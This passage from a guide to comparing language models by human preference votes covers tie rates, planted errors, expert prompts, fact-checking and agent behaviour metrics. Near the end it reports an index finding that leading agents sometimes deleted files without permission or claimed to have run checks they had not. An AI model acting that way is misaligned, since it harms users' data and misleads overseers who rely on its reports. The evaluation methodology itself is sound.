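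Experts miss differences too, so finding none doesn't prove that the answers are equal. Planting errors in the experts' batch helps estimate how often they miss one. Suppose they catch 90% of the planted errors and, among 100 real pairs, find none where only one answer has a serious error. Zero cases in 100 is consistent with experts finding such errors in up to about 3% of pairs, and they miss about a tenth of the cases, so the true share is probably below about 3.3%.

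### Control pairs from the same model

Pairs of different answers that one model wrote to the same prompt give a baseline for the tie rate and can also help explain an even split. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) used a similar design. For one answer, a tiny model wrote the first eight words so that text would appear without delay, and the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote the rest. Qwen3-235B wrote all of the other answer. Fifteen people each compared ten such pairs. They preferred the joint answer in 28.0% of cases and the one Qwen3-235B wrote alone in 22.7%, and called a tie in 49.3%.

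The study emphasizes that people preferred the joint answer or saw no difference in 77.3% of judgments, significantly more than 50%. But that test is almost impossible to fail when half the votes are ties. By the same measure, Qwen3-235B's solo answers scored 72.0%. If ties count as half-wins, the joint answers scored 52.7%, and the 90% interval runs from about 15 points behind to 52 points ahead, even before allowing for repeat votes by the same people. The data can't show that the two kinds of answer are equally good. They are more useful as a rough estimate of how often people call a tie when one model wrote nearly all the text on both sides.

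A team can add pure controls to its own comparison, which are pairs where both answers come from the same model. If raters agree with each other, or repeat their own verdicts, more often on the real pairs than on the controls, they are seeing something that distinguishes the two models. If the rates are the same, the models are either equal or different in ways that these raters miss, and the controls alone can't show which. Planting errors in some answers shows whether the same raters would have noticed a real difference.

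Very easy prompts need their own controls, because Tang and colleagues found more draws on them.

### Signs of split taste

If raters can say how strongly they prefer one answer, that is an easy way to help distinguish split taste from equal quality and missed differences. Equal quality and missed differences should mostly produce weak preferences. Split taste should produce strong preferences in both directions, which Zhang and colleagues found on 11% of pairs in one dataset and 15% in another.

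This works only if the strength of preference that raters report is informative, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) provides some evidence that it is. Using HelpSteer3, an Nvidia preference dataset, the paper set aside one annotator's vote, kept only the pairs on which all the remaining annotators favored the same answer, and checked whether the missing annotator agreed. Agreement was more likely when the others' preferences were stronger. But this test excluded pairs on which the remaining annotators were divided, where differences in taste would show up most clearly.

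People often seem sure of their labels even when they disagree with each other. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could pick several labels for an item but picked only one in 83% of responses. The researchers concluded that much of the variation came from differences between people rather than from individuals being unsure. But someone can pick a single label without having a firm opinion, so asking the same person to vote again would be a better test.

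An even overall vote can also hide groups of pairs with opposite results. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when the models had ordinary instructions about using facts from people's lives, participants preferred the answer with these memories 38.7% of the time and the one without them 41.9%. That looks close to even, but the results differed greatly among the three models that wrote the answers.

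| Model that wrote both answers | With memories preferred | Without memories preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

Memories seem to have helped two of the models a little and hurt the third a lot. Someone who saw only the total might have concluded that people disagreed about personalized answers, when much of the split depended on which model did the personalizing. It is therefore worth breaking down an even result by prompt type, language and rater group before attributing it to differences in taste.

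### Just-noticeable differences

In perception research, the just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that people can reliably detect. Engineers use it to decide how far they can compress a video before viewers see the damage. Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?* that it is most useful for high-quality video, where ordinary quality ratings are too coarse. They also found that studies with few participants may fail to detect a meaningful difference between an original video and one that is just noticeably worse.

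A just-noticeable difference is commonly defined as the gap at which people pick the better of two options 75% of the time, which is 191 Elo points. Raters in the planted-error test were right in 76.83% of their decisive votes, so one to three factual mistakes in a short answer were about one just-noticeable difference for them. The gaps between leading models on Arena's text board are far smaller, at 5 to 20 points.

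A gap below the threshold can still affect the votes. What a person notices varies from one look to the next, so even a small difference changes some votes, and about 9,500 decisive votes can reveal a 10-point gap that no single rater could see reliably. But a false citation that nobody checks changes no votes, so collecting more votes from the same people won't reveal it.

The comparison with vision breaks down in other ways:

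- Blur and brightness each have a scale that an experimenter can turn up in small steps. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), people noticed blur at level 1.24 and a change in brightness at level 8.91, on scales that run to 50. Two answers to a prompt differ in accuracy, length, tone and order all at once, and no single scale covers them.
- In text, a tiny change can matter enormously. Moving a decimal point in a drug dose alters one character.
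- Detecting an error in text depends on knowledge more than on eyesight. The programmer saw a security hole in a passage on which neither psychologist commented.
- Readers can see at once that two answers are different. What they may miss is which one is better, and a hint can make an error obvious that they would otherwise never have found.

A team can measure how many errors of one type it takes for its raters to notice a difference. For example, it can plant one, two or three wrong dates in one of two otherwise similar answers and find the number at which raters choose the other answer in 75% of votes that aren't ties. The result applies only to those raters and that type of error.

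### Combining the tests

Suppose models A and B each win half of 2,000 votes. Experts then spend 20 minutes on each of 100 of the answer pairs, about 33 hours in all. They find a factual error only in A's answer in 24 pairs and only in B's answer in 6. If both models made such errors equally often, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 700 times, so B is very probably more accurate and the voters missed the difference.

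The team can also estimate how many votes those errors should have changed. The raters of Findeis and colleagues gave the more accurate answer a score of 72%, which is 22 percentage points above an even split. If the team's raters do as well, B should gain 22 points on each of 18 net pairs in 100 and score about 54% overall instead of 50%. The margin of error on 2,000 votes is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Either the raters notice real errors less often than planted ones, or A's answers are winning votes for something else, such as their length. Fitting the scores again with style control would help to test the second possibility.

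## Choosing prompts and raters that show a difference

When 2,000 votes split evenly and the team still suspects a difference, another 2,000 of the same kind will probably split evenly too. The team can instead change the prompts, the raters, the question they answer or the measure. Each of these changes costs more per judgment, and some can reveal a gap that matters to only a few users.

### Harder prompts

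Arena has ranked models separately on hard prompts since May 2024. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) presented this ranking as a response to growing interest in questions that test the limits of what models can do. A prompt counts as hard if it meets at least six of seven criteria, such as specificity, domain knowledge and technical accuracy, and about a third of prompts qualify.

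Arena Expert, launched in November 2025, is much stricter and keeps 5.5% of prompts. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model reads only the prompt and judges whether it shows an expert's reasoning and framing. The label therefore describes the prompt, not the voter, who may be a professional or a student pasting in an exercise.

A ranking with fewer votes looks more spread out by chance alone. To allow for this, LMArena drew 20 random samples from all prompts and 20 from the hard prompts, each with as many votes as Arena Expert, and compared the spread of the top 30 models.

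| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Spread of the top 30 | Votes needed on these prompts | Total votes to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 56 points | 100 | 100 |
| Hard | about 33% | 66 points | 72 | 220 |
| Expert | 5.5% | 84 points | 44 | 810 |

The last two columns follow from the rule that the votes needed fall with the square of the gap. Expert prompts stretch the gaps by a factor of 1.5, so 44 expert votes do the work of 100 ordinary ones. But a site that has to wait for visitors to write expert prompts needs 810 votes in all to get those 44. (Chance adds some scatter to all three spreads, so the true stretch is probably a little more than 1.5.)

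Filtering existing votes makes a difference between two models easier to detect only if the gap grows by a factor of more than 1/√s, where s is the share of votes kept. The gap would have to grow 4.3-fold for Arena Expert and 1.7-fold for hard prompts, and for the field as a whole neither filter widens it by nearly that much. At its launch, the Expert ranking had a clear range of scores but no clear winner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking led with 1501 ± 26 points, but its interval overlapped those of seven other models, so its rank spread was 1 to 8.

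A private team is in a better position because it can write or buy hard prompts and doesn't have to throw any votes away. If Arena's figures carry over, an expert prompt is worth using as long as a vote on it costs less than about 2.25 times an ordinary vote.

Expert prompts widen the rating gap much more for some pairs of models than for others. In data from December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* rated Claude Opus 4.5 at 1460 and Grok 4.1 at 1465 on general prompts, but at 1545 and 1440 on expert prompts. Detecting the 5-point gap would take about 38,000 decisive votes, while detecting the 105-point gap would take fewer than 100. This case is extreme, since Opus 4.5 gained more from expert prompts than any of the other 138 models in the study. Some of that gain is probably luck, because it is the largest of 139 noisy differences.

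### Thinking modes on easy and difficult prompts

Scale AI offered some Claude models both with and without extended thinking, which allows a cleaner test because the two versions are the same model with different amounts of computation. Scale AI had a language model grade its Showdown prompts from 1 to 5 for difficulty. In direct comparisons, the thinking versions won more often on prompts graded 4 or 5 and had little or no advantage on easier ones. Most prompts were graded 3 or lower, meaning a high school or undergraduate education would be enough to answer them.

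Despite their advantage on difficult prompts, the thinking versions of Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored 26, 27 and 42 points below the ordinary versions in Showdown's ranking with all style controls on. Some of that gap comes from the control for loading time, which counts against slow models.

LMArena's December study found a similar pattern across developers. It subtracted each model's general score from its expert score, and the median difference was +15 points for the 42 thinking models and −9 for the 97 others. Thinking models also tend to be newer, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI did better on expert prompts, so thinking may explain only part of the 24-point gap. Opus 4.5's difference was larger without thinking (+85) than with it (+52).

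Filtering saves votes when the advantage exists only on difficult prompts. Suppose a fifth of prompts are difficult, the thinking version wins 60% of votes on those, and the two versions are level on the rest. The thinking version then wins 52% of votes overall, and the team needs about 4,900 decisive votes to detect that advantage. If the team counts only votes on difficult prompts, it needs about 200, which it would get from about 1,000 votes on unfiltered prompts.

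### Specialists as raters and as writers of prompts

Specialists don't necessarily agree with each other more than other people do. Agreement was only 55% among Hwang and colleagues' experts and 77% to 80% among Jin and colleagues' PhD students, but neither study had a crowd vote on the same pairs, so we can't tell what the specialists added. In the 2024 check on Arena, visitors and experts did vote on the same pairs, and the two experts agreed with each other about as often as visitors agreed with them, or more often.

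The better argument for specialists is that they notice more errors. On errors like those that Findeis and colleagues planted, one vote from an expert who caught every error would be worth about five from the non-expert raters in that study. An expert who costs ten times as much is poor value if non-experts can see the errors, but the only option if they can't.

Indirect evidence suggests that hard prompts bring crowd votes closer to specialists' verdicts. LMArena compared its Expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which professionals judge work from their own occupations. The two tests had five models in common, if Arena's thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 is treated as the one in GDPval, and they ranked nine of the ten pairs in the same order. They differed only on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which were 4 points apart on Arena, well within the margin of error. GDPval ranked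 GPT-4o last. On Arena's general prompts, weighted equally across eight occupations, a version of GPT-4o was seventh with 1436 points, ahead of Grok 4 with 1414. On expert prompts, that version dropped out of the top 30, while Grok 4 scored 1434.

Educated raters tend to write easy prompts when they can ask whatever they like. On Showdown, 88.6% of users had a college degree and more than half had an advanced or professional one, yet most of their prompts were easy. Recent benchmarks therefore pay specialists to write the tasks. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), professionals, including doctors with experience at leading American hospitals, listed the three to five most common tasks in their daily work, and those lists guided the prompts. The specialists also wrote the rubrics, which list the points a good answer should contain. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research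 group, uses rubrics to score answers on 1,346 tasks in 80 categories, including finance, healthcare and law.

An expert can write a rubric once, and cheaper graders can then apply it to every new model. They can't use it to credit a good point that the expert didn't think of. If the grader is a language model, it may also favor its own answers. In September 2026, Arena reported that language model graders prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

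### Finer questions

A ballot that records the strength of each preference can reduce the number of votes needed if strong preferences favor one model more than weak ones do. Suppose 30% of votes are strong and 60% of those go to model A, while the weak votes split 51 to 49 in A's favor. If all votes count equally, A gets 53.7%, and the team needs about 1,430 votes to detect that lead. If only strong votes count, the team needs about 200 of them, which means collecting about 650 votes in total. The team has to choose the weighting before it sees the results, and the saving disappears if strong preferences split as evenly as weak ones.

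Raters may agree less when they grade each answer separately than when they compare two. Zhao and colleagues had the same 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing pairs and by scoring each painting from 1 to 5, on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Kendall's W, which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly several people rank the same items, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and criterion, and the advantage tended to be larger on subjective criteria such as artistic conception.

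The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but the researchers report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgments. This result comes from paintings and may not apply to chat answers, and some evidence from text points the other way. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, grades on a 0-to-4 scale had higher chance-corrected agreement than choices between two answers, but the two figures use different coefficients, so they aren't strictly comparable.

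Scores are still useful alongside comparisons, because a comparison doesn't show whether either painting is any good. Zhao and colleagues took the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on and used them as fixed points for the ranking. With these anchors, two scoring methods differed by an average of 0.157 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 without them. For two language models, it should be enough to have raters compare every pair of responses and score a small sample.

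Separate questions about accuracy, clarity and tone can reveal differences that cancel out in an overall vote, such as when one model is more accurate and the other is easier to read. Asking five questions means running five tests, and a Bonferroni correction raises the votes needed for each by about half. The extra questions add no information if raters give their overall favorite the win on every question. A team can check for this in a pilot by counting how often a rater picks the same answer on all the questions.

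Raters' written reasons for their votes help to separate missed errors from matters of taste, but these take time to write, so it makes sense to ask for them on only a random sample of pairs. *Computer Agent Arena*, which compares agents that operate a computer, includes a similar step that converts people's preferences between two agents into structured feedback.

### Checking facts as well as counting votes

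In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with the accuracy of the answers. The process uses a random sample of battles.

1. Software splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that a web search could confirm or refute.
2. Search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates the estimates against a set of claims with verified labels.
3. The answer with the higher average probability wins the battle, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win.
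4. A single Bradley-Terry fit combines these results with the human votes. By default, facts have a weight of 25%.

If only one answer makes checkable claims, the two answers tie when those claims are true overall, and the answer making them loses when they are false. Battles where neither answer makes checkable claims affect the result only through the votes.

Arena had checked more than 2 million claims by the launch. Of the text battles, 76% had at least one checkable claim. Answers averaged five claims, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim.

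Across models, the factual score had only a weak positive correlation with the preference score. When facts were given more weight, the scores of OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed the same, those of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed the same, and those of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Voters therefore either miss much of the difference in accuracy or care more about other things.

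Checking facts can also take fewer pairs than voting. Suppose 87% of one model's claims are true and 84% of the other's, with five claims per answer and independent errors. Comparing the models' average accuracy would reveal the difference in about 430 pairs. The less accurate model makes 15 more errors per 100 answers. If voters reacted to these errors as Findeis and colleagues' raters did to planted ones, the more accurate model would score about 53.3%, which takes about 1,800 votes to detect. Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so 430 pairs is probably too low.

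Because the method compares averages, an answer with nine true claims out of ten loses to an answer with one true claim, even if the first is far more useful. Arena relies on the human votes to correct for this bias. A company that gives medical information may want a weight higher than 25%.

### Watching what users do

Agents, which are models that use tools to complete a whole task, are harder to judge from two answers on a screen. Arena's agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses no pairwise votes. According to Arena, the site gives each session a randomly chosen model and records what happens. The first version combined five signals:

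- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after a correction
- how many tries it needed to recover from a failed command
- whether it called a tool that doesn't exist.

Because models are assigned to users at random, a difference in outcomes is due to the model and not to the kind of user who prefers it. Arena reports the result as "net improvement" over the average model. On 13 August 2026, after 1.8 million sessions, Claude Opus 5 ranked first at +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol second at +10.86%.

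Few private teams could match that precision. Telling a 72% success rate from a 70% one takes about 8,100 sessions per model. With 1,000 sessions per model, a team would usually miss a difference smaller than about 6 percentage points. But the sessions cost nothing extra if the product already has users.

Behavioral measures are easy to define badly. Arena's original steerability signal scored only what happened after a user corrected the agent. Suppose model A makes a mistake in 10% of sessions and fixes half of those mistakes, while model B makes one in 30% and fixes 80%. The old score favors B by 80% to 50%, although B leaves an unfixed mistake in 6% of sessions and A in only 5%. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because each model's own mistakes affect which of its sessions are scored. Arena changed the signal on 30 September to cover every turn it can judge, and made a similar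 change to the signal for failed commands on 12 October. These changes shifted many models' results.

Behavior can also reveal faults that users don't notice and so don't complain about. In October 2026, Arena's Alignment Index compared 27 models over 90,000 agent sessions and found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

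### Whether a gap on hard prompts matters

If a team keeps changing the test until a difference appears, it may end up measuring something few of its users care about. For example, Opus 4.5 leads Grok 4.1 by 105 points on Arena's expert prompts, so it should win 65% of votes there. But if those are 5.5% of all prompts and Grok 4.1 leads by 5 points overall, Grok 4.1 must lead by about 11 points on the other 94.5%. That makes Grok 4.1 the slightly better choice for most of Arena's visitors.

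The usual argument for filtering prompts is that some matter more than others. A wrong answer about a contract can do more harm than a thousand dull birthday messages, and a law firm gets many more questions about contracts than Arena does. There is also no neutral mix of prompts. About 28% of Arena's prompts concern software and IT, while coding makes up 12.4% of Showdown's, though the categories don't match exactly. An even result on either site depends on that site's mix of prompts as much as an expert ranking depends on how its prompts were filtered.

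This reply is convincing if the team says which prompts matter before it sees the votes, but not if it starts with an even result and then looks for a subset where its favorite wins. Arena sorts prompts into 23 occupational fields. If two models are equally good, 23 independent tests at the 5% level have a 69% chance of showing a significant difference in at least one field. Any lead found this way needs to be confirmed with new votes on new prompts before anyone relies on it.

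### How to choose

It is sensible to start with the cheapest checks and stop when one of them settles the decision.

1. Estimate how often users send each kind of prompt and how much a bad answer would cost. If hard prompts are rare and the stakes are low, a level result is already the answer, and the team can skip to step 6.
2. If most answers make factual claims, check the claims in a few hundred of the pairs that people have already voted on.
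3. Sort the existing votes by difficulty, using labels based on the prompt alone. If one model leads on the hard ones, write new hard prompts and collect new votes.
4. If spotting an error takes training, hire specialists in that field, and plant some errors to see how many they catch.
5. If the product is an agent, assign the models to users at random and count finished tasks, unfixed mistakes and unauthorized actions.
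6. If the models are still level and the intervals are narrow enough to show it, choose on price and speed.

The last step can save more than the earlier steps cost. On 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had 1502 points on Arena's text board and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 1498. The median cost per task was 46 cents for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1 cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.
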